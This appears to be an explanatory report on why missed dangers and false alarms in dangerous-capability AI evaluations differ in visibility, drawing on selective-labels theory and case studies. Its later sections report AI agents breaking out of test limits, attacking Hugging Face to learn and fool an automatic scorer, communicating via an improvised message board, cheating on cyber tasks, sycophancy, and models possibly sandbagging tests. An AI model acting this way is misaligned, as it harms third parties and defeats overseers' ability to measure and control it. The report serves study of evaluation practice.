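# Which AI evaluation errors become visible: false alarms and missed dangers

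## What are a false alarm and a missed danger in AI testing?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a chemical weapon. Government institutes, independent research groups and the companies that build the most capable models run these tests. The results affect whether a model is released to the public, and in what form. Evaluators can raise a false alarm by warning of a danger that the model does not pose, or miss a danger that it does pose. The two mistakes differ in how likely anyone is to discover them.

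Some tests resemble exams. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with a US government centre, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve honest or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, which generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. Scale wants to learn how much "uplift" a model gives, meaning the help it adds to what a person already knows, and the share of right answers is only an indirect measure of that.

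Other tests resemble a field exercise. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how three OpenAI models performed against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had no deliberately planted way in. Each model's goal was to gain administrator control over the research part of the network, with no hint of how to do it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

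Both kinds of test follow four steps, according to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. Evaluators first choose a measure of the harm they worry about, such as the number of backdoors a model might slip into a company's code each month. They then build a proxy task that resembles the harmful act or contains easier parts of it. The third step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget to get the best performance they can out of the model. Finally, they extrapolate from the proxy to the real setting. The verdict is their final conclusion about the model. Reaching it takes judgment as well as a score, since someone has to decide what 12 successes out of 12 on a simulated network mean for a real one.

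### Who tests, and what follows from the verdict

Developers test their own models under safety policies they write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such policy, under which the developer starts with preliminary tests and, if those cannot rule out a hazardous skill, runs deeper ones with more elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers gave the policy half marks on this point because the developer offered no evidence that its effort would match that of a determined attacker.

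Outside evaluators work by agreement with the developer. For instance, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had earlier or greater access. Participation was voluntary. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and when they saw private information, the developer could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

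Governments have their own testers. AISI, a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe. Its American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Both institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues note. But AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, and the American arrangements are also voluntary.

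So the company still decides whether to release the model to everyone, restrict it, or withhold it. A restricted model is open only to chosen partners, or open to the public with some abilities blocked by safeguards, such as classifiers that stop certain requests. A withheld model is unavailable to anyone outside the company except, perhaps, official testers. OpenAI restricted GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, the company told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version came with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted fuller access.

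### The two errors

A **false alarm** is a conclusion that a model has, or may well have, a dangerous capability that it lacks. A **missed danger** is a mistaken conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability or is safe to use.

The terms "false alarm" and "missed danger" keep their meaning whichever hypothesis is being tested, unlike the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error". If testers start by assuming that a model is harmless, a false alarm is a type I error. If they assume it is dangerous until shown otherwise, as a cautious regulator might, a missed danger is the type I error. "False positive" is also ambiguous unless the positive class is defined, so *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) has to specify that risk is the positive class for its figures to be clear.

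A single test can lead evaluators into either error. AISI itself listed the distortions in its Zero Energy test, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. A faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal services from the start, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' own defences was off. All three made the models look more capable. But better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. Concluding from this test that the models can break into hardened companies therefore risks a false alarm, while treating the result as the limit of their ability risks a missed danger.

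Tests that measure only hazardous knowledge overstate risk, according to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, because a model may know dangerous facts and still refuse to share them. Tests that measure only refusal understate risk, since a model can refuse most requests and still give usable help on the few it answers. Cheating can also make a score misleading, because a model that passes a task by cheating has not proved that it has the skill the task was meant to measure. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and that all five cheated.

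### A wrong verdict, a wrong decision and a harm

People often confuse a wrong judgment about what a model can do, a wrong decision about releasing it, and harm, though each can occur without the others.

A wrong verdict need not lead to harm. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model cannot write working attack code when it can. If nobody asks it to, or if safeguards stop those who do, no harm results. The verdict is still a missed danger, but nobody has reason to look into it.

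Harm can also follow a correct verdict. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over its simulated network when the safeguards were disabled. The public version has them on. If a criminal got around those safeguards and used the model in a real attack, AISI's verdict would still be correct. The fault would lie with the safeguards or with the decision to rely on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between capabilities that go undetected, capabilities whose significance evaluators misjudge, and accurate results that decision-makers override. The testers are not to blame for that last kind of failure.

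Harm can also occur during testing, without any release decision. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its own cyber tests, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and had resumed most of its testing by October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### When an error becomes visible

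An error is visible when someone has found it, made it known and traced it to the verdict that contained it. This requires the model to face a fair test and someone to record the result.

A *fair test* would reveal a capability if the model had it, and would not credit the model with a capability it lacks. Public use can be such a test, because millions of people try things that no evaluator thought of. Release does not guarantee a fair test, however, because when a classifier blocks a user's request, the user learns very little about the model behind it.

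*Recording* fails more often than one might expect. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to AP. In June 2026, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* relayed a report that the administration had ordered the centre to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An evaluator may well have found that an earlier verdict was wrong, but if it does not publish the finding, the error is not visible in the sense used here.

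*Tracing* requires a verdict specific enough to be proved wrong. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that does not say how testers elicited them is a claim about only one testing configuration. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' public reports often omit such details. Tracing also requires investigators to link the harm to a particular model. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack knocked out online benefit services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. When AISI published its results the following week, the government had not yet said who was behind the attack, according to TRT Haber. Until investigators can name the model, nobody can tell whether any evaluator had cleared it.

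Occasionally an underestimate of AI capabilities comes to light. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. The prediction was a forecast about models in general, not a verdict on one of them. The error became visible because AISI ran the test, published the result and admitted that it had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer.

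What an outsider can observe depends heavily on whether the model is out:

| | The model is dangerous | The model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | Misuse, accidents or researchers' demonstrations can reveal the danger. If evaluators had cleared the model, a missed danger comes to light. | Ordinary use, with no dangerous feat on record. If evaluators had warned, the warning looks weaker as attempts fail. |
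| **Withheld** | Whatever the developer or official testers publish, and little else. | Whatever the developer or official testers publish, and little else. |

In the bottom row, where the model is withheld, outsiders can't tell a sound warning from a false alarm, which skews any count of known errors. A missed danger can also stay hidden there if evaluators clear a model that the company then shelves for commercial reasons. The exception is a harm that escapes from testing, as in AISI's incident. Restricted models fall between the rows because partners may see a good deal, while the public sees the version with the blocks on.

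### Why a failed test is weak evidence

When a model completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can do at least that much, provided it did not cheat or get an accidental head start, but a failure shows only that the model failed with those prompts, tools and budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. Its main example is a 2024 test called CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw in software. Another team gave the same model better supporting software in a project called Naptime, and it exploited 71% with a single attempt at each and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR from the same year in which, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation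 changed results far more than differences between model versions did.

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that yields an upper bound, but its bound applies to a fixed product and a known set of adversaries, so its disagreement with Barnett and Thiergart is smaller than it seems. If 100 full-time contractors cannot get dangerous help out of a model, lone terrorists probably cannot either, because they are fewer and less skilled. Barnett and Thiergart accept that reasoning in principle for misuse by people, but they doubt that current evaluators have such an advantage over attackers, especially over a hostile state. They add that a model acting on its own might deliberately underperform in tests. On either account, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, undermines the bound, because attackers can then modify the model as freely as the testers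 did, and no team of contractors can stand in for everyone who will ever work on it.

Better tools can also overturn a negative verdict. A model that could not do something in March may manage it in September with better software. Redwood proposes repeating the tests as methods advance, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. By the definition above, a March verdict that the model *lacks* the capability was a missed danger all along, even if no evaluator could have known it then. But a verdict that the model had failed a stated set of tests, with a stated budget, would still be true.

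Even when outsiders have full access to a model, a missed danger is therefore easier to expose than a false alarm. One person can refute the claim that a model lacks a capability by getting it to work once. Refuting the claim that the model has the capability requires people to try hard and fail repeatedly, and each failure is only weak evidence. A precautionary classification, which means only that tests could not rule out the danger, is even harder to refute because it can be correct even if the model turns out to be harmless.

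## Why does the release decision determine which errors are counted?

An evaluator's verdict helps decide whether a model is released, and that decision determines most of the evidence people later use to judge the verdict. Suppose testers conclude that a model could help an amateur break into company networks, so the developer keeps it in-house. Outsiders never get to try it, so there are no failed break-ins to cast doubt on the warning. If the testers had cleared the same model, the developer would have released it, and any amateur who used it to break into a network would have shown that the testers were wrong.

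OpenAI's forecasts of how its models will behave show the effect on a small scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared the forecast with real traffic, which is possible only if the company releases the model. For GPT-5.4, a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking" occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Calculator hacking is misbehaviour rather than a dangerous capability, but the feedback works the same way. OpenAI found the forecasting error because people were using the model. If the forecast had been 21 times too high and the company had shelved the model because of it, there would have been no traffic to compare it with.

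### Selective labels

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true answer for a case, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which ones can be seen. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its main example. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether he comes back. If he stays in jail, nobody learns what he would have done. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detention hides both whether the defendant would have failed to appear and whether he would have committed another crime, the outcomes that the courts' risk-scoring tools are meant to predict. Anyone who builds or checks such a tool has to work from records that judges' decisions have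 already filtered.

Loans show more clearly that the filter works in one direction. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that wanted software to help with small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans its human officers had approved. D'Amour could look up whether a borrower had defaulted when the software would have rejected a loan the officers approved, but not when it would have approved one they refused. So the company could check whether its officers had been too trusting, but not whether they had been too cautious. These mistakes also hurt different people, since defaults cost the lender money while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

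Doctors have known about a similar problem for decades. If only the patients who look ill get the definitive test, the first examination's apparent accuracy is distorted because nobody checks the other patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical name for this, verification bias, to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. In medicine, a suspicious first result leads to a closer look, so false alarms tend to come to light and missed cases tend to stay hidden. The pattern is reversed for AI release decisions because the errors that become visible depend on which verdict leads to a check.

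### One hundred models

Suppose evaluators test 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. They catch 16 of the dangerous models (80%) and miss 4, and they wrongly flag 8 of the safe ones (10%). The developers restrict the 24 flagged models and release the other 76. The evaluators have made 12 errors: 8 false alarms and 4 missed dangers.

Now suppose, for illustration, that a missed danger has a one in four chance of coming to light after release, and that nobody tests the restricted models again. On average, one of the 4 missed dangers comes to light and none of the 8 false alarms does, so the public record shows only one of the 12 errors.

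Next, imagine a more alarmist evaluator who catches just as many dangerous models but wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones:

| | Careful evaluator | Alarmist evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 16 | 16 |
| Safe models flagged (false alarms) | 8 | 24 |
| Dangerous models cleared (missed dangers) | 4 | 4 |
| Models restricted | 24 | 40 |
| Models released | 76 | 60 |
| All errors | 12 | 28 |
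| Errors expected on the public record | 1 | 1 |

The alarmist makes more than twice as many errors as the careful evaluator. Only 16 of the alarmist's 40 warnings are right, compared with 16 of the careful evaluator's 24. Yet the expected number of errors on the public record is one for each of them. An evaluator who flagged all 100 models would make 80 false alarms and could never have an error on the record.

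Outsiders can't identify the alarmist from the number of restrictions, even though 40 is a lot more than 24, because they don't know how many of the models are dangerous. Forty restrictions and one exposed mistake would also fit a world with 44 dangerous models, in which an evaluator flagged 40 of them, missed 4 and raised no false alarms. The same record is therefore consistent with either 28 errors or 4.

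D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for measuring how much this ignorance matters when someone proposes a new way of deciding. Suppose a new team of evaluators would clear 10 of the careful evaluator's 24 restricted models and agrees with the careful evaluator about everything else. The new team makes 10 fewer errors if those 10 models are all safe, and 10 more if they are all dangerous. The existing record cannot narrow that range, because the range depends only on the models that the careful evaluator restricted and the new team would release, and the record doesn't show whether those models are safe.

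If chance decides which evaluator gets which model, we can compare two evaluators without ever learning which restricted models were dangerous. Each evaluator's pool then contains about the same share of dangerous models, so any extra restrictions by one evaluator must be either additional dangers caught or additional false alarms. In the example, the alarmist restricts 16 more models out of 100 and misses just as many dangers, so all 16 must be extra false alarms, which matches the true difference between 24 and 8. The randomised trials that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse rely on this logic. It gives only the difference in false alarms between the two evaluators, not either one's total. Nobody assigns AI models to rival evaluators at random, and the calculation also needs a count of missed dangers that is complete, or equally incomplete for both evaluators.

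### How little silence proves

Even for released models, a record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. Of the careful evaluator's 76 released models, 4 are dangerous, so a model picked at random has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that model has caused no trouble in the months since its release. On average, 3 of the 4 dangerous models and all 72 safe ones cause no trouble in that time, so the chance that this model is dangerous has fallen only to 3 in 75, or 4.0%.

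A lack of reported problems is stronger evidence of safety when problems are more likely to be detected. If a missed danger had a 90% chance of being detected, the same lack of reports would lower the probability of a missed danger to about 0.6%. Anyone reassured by a lack of reports is therefore making an assumption about the chance of detection, usually without stating it.

The overall record is just as easy to misread. Each evaluator misses 4 dangers, and each missed danger has a one in four chance of being exposed, so the careful evaluator and the alarmist each have about a 32% chance of a spotless record. People who look only at the careful evaluator's released models would on average see 75 of 76 work out as promised and might conclude that the evaluator is right almost 99% of the time, when the true figure over all 100 models is 88%. For the alarmist, they would see 59 of 60, which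 is over 98%, when the true figure is 72%.

### Apple tasting and the mistake that repeats itself

The evaluators in the example make their judgments once and never revise them. Real evaluators might improve with experience, depending on what experience they get.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long turned the question into a mathematical game in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992) and developed it further in *Apple tasting* (2000). A learner receives apples one at a time and must either taste each one or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is throwing away a good one, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. Researchers call this one-sided feedback. Releasing a model corresponds to tasting an apple, and withholding it corresponds to throwing the apple away.

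A learner that sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts could keep updating its estimates from those outcomes and accept whatever currently looks good. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that this method can fail permanently. Suppose one in ten of a bank's loan applicants belongs to a group whose records have nothing in common with anyone else's, so the bank can learn about the group only by lending to its members. On average, they are just barely worth lending to, and a few unlucky early loans can push the bank's estimate for the group slightly below its cutoff. The bank then stops lending to them, gets no more data about them, and never corrects its estimate. It keeps refusing good applicants, and its losses grow in proportion to time.

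Retraining can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of one type and one in ten of another. The lender starts with a slight preference for the rarer type, so it lends only to them, and they all repay. When the lender retrains its model on those loans, the preference becomes as strong as the model allows, whereas data on all the applicants would have led it to accept everybody. The lender has a perfect repayment record even though it turns away 90% of the applicants who would repay. An alarmist evaluator who reasoned the same way would take the good behaviour of the few released models as proof that the strict standard was working.

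To escape, the learner has to taste some apples that it expects to be rotten. The original proposal, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, was to taste a few of the rejected apples at random, less and less often over time. Their own method adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and accepts any case whose estimate plus margin clears the cutoff. The margin is wide for kinds of case that the learner has rarely seen, and it shrinks as data come in. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) shows that whenever a rule is learnable at all in this setting, a learner can learn it without making random choices, provided the true rule is among those the learner is considering.

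Exploring leads to mistakes, and the theory can measure how many. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) compares two barrels. In the first, every variety of apple is good except one. The learner can taste everything and make at most one mistake, because the first bad mouthful identifies the rotten variety. In the second, every variety is rotten except one. A learner that throws everything away is wrong each time the good variety comes up and never finds out, while a learner that tastes each new variety is wrong almost every time. With the best compromise, mistakes grow with the square root of the number of apples, so the learner makes on the order of 100 mistakes on 10,000 apples. If it learned the truth about every apple, including those it threw away, it would make at most one. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which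 apple to examine next, but by that paper's criteria, mistakes in the mostly rotten barrel still grow with roughly the square root.

Raman and colleagues also restate a general bound from the original work. Suppose a learner that always finds out whether each apple was rotten would taste at most 4 rotten apples and throw away at most 4 good ones. The original method can turn it into a learner for the one-sided game whose expected number of mistakes over 10,000 apples is at most 4 + 2√(10,000 × 4) = 404. The 4 rotten apples add only 4 to this bound, while the 4 good apples thrown away, which are the false alarms, account for the other 400.

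A decision-maker needs exploration to find out the truth, but exploring is not always worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues mention earlier work on spam filters in which simply learning from accepted emails did better than the random tasting of the original proposal. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) studies when a lender should stop lending to a group of indistinguishable applicants whose repayment rate is unknown. If the lender values later profits less than present ones, the best policy is to lend until the estimated rate falls below a limit and then stop for good. The limit starts out lenient and tightens as evidence builds up. The estimate never changes after lending stops, so even a lender who follows the best policy may end up permanently wrong about a creditworthy group after a run of bad luck. The best policy always keeps some chance of accepting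 only if the lender gives the distant future as much weight as the present.

### Where AI models differ from loans and apples

The most obvious difference is that the apple-tasting results treat all mistakes as equally bad, while releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon could be far worse than withholding a harmless one. A developer therefore has no reason to release models at random to see whether the warnings were right. Any exploration has to take a safer form, such as retesting restricted models under controlled conditions.

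There are also far fewer AI models than loans, and a bank can learn from thousands of applicants a year. If evaluators judged only 10 models, with the same error rates as the careful evaluator above, they would expect 0.4 missed dangers and 0.1 errors on the public record, so there would usually be nothing to learn from. The theory of apple tasting predicts good results in the long run, but AI evaluators may not judge enough models to reach them.

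The lessons also go out of date. In the loan and apple examples, the thing being learned doesn't change, so what the learner finds out today still helps tomorrow. AI evaluators replace their tests as models become too capable for them, so exposing a false alarm from two years ago might reveal little about whether today's evaluators are too cautious. It would still be informative if the error came from a habit that carries over between tests, such as always reading doubtful results as danger.

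Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that the decision about one case does not affect the outcome of another. That may be roughly true of loans, but it is doubtful for AI models. An attacker who already has one capable model gains less from a second, so the harm from releasing a model depends partly on which others are available.

Releasing a model also reveals less about it than a loan reveals about a borrower. The bank always learns whether the borrower repaid, and whoever bites into an apple learns whether it was rotten, but a dangerous model can be on the market for years before anyone uses it for harm. The example therefore gives a missed danger only a one-in-four chance of becoming visible, whereas standard models of one-sided feedback assume it always does. This makes the problem worse because most missed dangers stay hidden too.

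However, the line between releasing and withholding a model is less sharp than the line between lending and refusing, because the developer makes the final decision and can restrict the model instead. Bail is somewhat similar, since the judge sets an amount and the defendant goes home only if he pays it. When a verdict does not fully determine what happens next, some evidence about whether the warnings were right still becomes available.

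The most important difference is that an AI model can be examined without being released. A court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done outside, but a developer can let outsiders test a model before launch, and can keep letting them test it if it never launches. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access and more time would reduce both kinds of error, since testers could rerun their tests and would have more context for interpreting them. Private testing can even be a fairer test than release, since developers can give testers a version that doesn't refuse requests. In practice, testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

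If developers routinely allowed such testing, the missing labels in the 100-model example could be obtained. But they would come from tests, and according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Models that hide what they can do may pose a deeper obstacle. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a model that can draw every distinction its testers draw can imitate a weaker model perfectly, and that the same testers would not expose it by probing harder, although different testers might. If that is right, a model that fails every test in private could be harmless or hiding its abilities, and a developer that wanted to withdraw a warning would have to assume that the model had cooperated.

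## How do missed dangers come to light?

Private tests mostly expose the dangers that testers think to look for. In 2025 and 2026 people learned of other dangerous or unwanted behaviour from ordinary users, a developer's monitoring, a victim's alarm system, searches of old records and the repair of a faulty test. These discoveries all came late, but each exposes a missed danger only if it contradicts an earlier verdict.

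### Public use: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

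The update had passed a review before launch. Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, as did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and launched the update. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

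This missed danger became fully visible. Users' reactions revealed the fault, and OpenAI made it public and traced it to the review that had let the update through. OpenAI's explanation also separates two mistakes. The quantitative tests missed the fault because none of them measured the relevant behaviour. The expert testers had vague but correct concerns, and the people who overruled them made the wrong decision. Without the explanation, outsiders could not have told these mistakes apart, because they would not have known that the testers had doubts.

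Two days is very fast, and the conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and any of them could run into the fault in an ordinary conversation. The A/B test had also put the model in front of real users, but it did not reveal the problem. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company had also added thumbs-up ratings to the update's training, so the test partly rewarded the fault it should have caught.

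Wide use therefore reveals a missed danger only if the danger shows up in normal use and someone is tracking a measure that changes when it does. Millions of conversations about recipes and homework would not reveal that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Monitoring: the espionage campaign of September 2025

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch what customers do with it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its model Claude write and run software. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts, alerted affected organisations and worked out what had happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology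 companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The company published the report on 13 November, about two months after it noticed the activity.

Anthropic had recently argued that AI models had become truly useful for cyber operations, citing evaluations in which their cyber abilities doubled in six months. It had given no public assurance that the campaign plainly contradicted, but it was surprised by how quickly those abilities turned up in real attacks at scale. The case shows late discovery and a failed safeguard, since the attackers talked Claude into helping by posing as security professionals doing defensive work, but it does not show that an evaluator had wrongly cleared the model.

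The campaign is hard to interpret even as evidence of what Claude could do. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and they had built special software around the model. Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret. To find out whether Claude could run such a campaign alone, an evaluator would still need a controlled test.

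Monitoring is also more likely to catch heavy misuse than light misuse. Anthropic says in its full report that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, and that the deception had kept the attackers unnoticed long enough to launch their campaign. A smaller attack would presumably have been harder to notice. Anthropic can also see only how people use Claude, not what the same group does with a rival's model. No developer can monitor people who run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers.

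### A victim notices: Hugging Face, July 2026

The Hugging Face case comes closest to a real-world check on a published verdict about a dangerous capability. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released a family of models led by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one step below "Critical", the top level in the company's safety policy. According to the card, the models could find security flaws and build pieces of an attack in tests, but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves. OpenAI had reached the same verdict when it previewed Sol, citing tests involving the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. It had added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

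By the day of the release, agents running on Sol and on a more capable unreleased model had already begun to attack Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure their full ability. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

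Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, when its security system, which uses AI models to sort serious warnings from noise, flagged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company did not know which model was behind the attack and mentioned two possibilities, both wrong: a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving, or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

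On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity. The company found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the breach, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July, so the alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face breach may have come from a separate break-in.

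OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. Axios reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. This is the clearest wrong assurance in the case, because staff had evidence of misbehaviour and still concluded that the models were safe to keep running. The public learned of it on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

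Whether the verdict of 9 July was also wrong is disputed. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, compared the attack with the wording of OpenAI's policy. Under that policy, a model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought so too, but noted that the policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not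 answer Nolan's questions about this.

OpenAI wrote in its 21 July disclosure that the incident implied that abilities seen in official tests do apply in real-world settings. But it still rated the updated Sol High when it released it in August.

It is hard to tell from outside whether Sol should have been rated Critical. The system card covers Sol, but the unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and no published assessment of that model existed to be contradicted. The card's statement about end-to-end attacks describes only what the models managed in testing, so it can be true even if the rating is wrong. To show that Sol deserved the Critical label, someone would have to establish what it did, or could have done, without the stronger model's help.

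The public account of the attack also changed as more people examined the records. In July OpenAI said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and concluded instead that the agents had already found a way to produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed signals in May and June comes from the company's own investigation.

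### Searches of old records

After an accident, people have a reason to read records that nobody had read before. By 28 July OpenAI had found that its models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI also reported that, in separate incidents, two outside groups testing its models found that the models had reached the public internet and gone beyond the intended limits of the tests.

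Within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, as Axios notes. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, after a search of its records. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest breach had therefore gone unannounced for about three months.

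Anthropic's breaches were discovered late, and they do not by themselves contradict a conclusion about what its models could do. The assumption that the tests could not affect anyone outside was wrong.

The run of disclosures in late July came from companies looking harder, and some of the events were months old. It does not mean that agents began to misbehave more often that month. Any count of AI incidents by publication date depends on how hard companies search, so a company that never searches its records will look better than one that does.

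### Repair of a faulty test: FrontierMath, June 2026

Sometimes the test was wrong and the model has done nothing new. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 12 June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the correction addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In an essay on AI measurement errors, Childs (2026) writes that one leading model's score rose from about a third to about three quarters on the corrected set, although the model had not changed.

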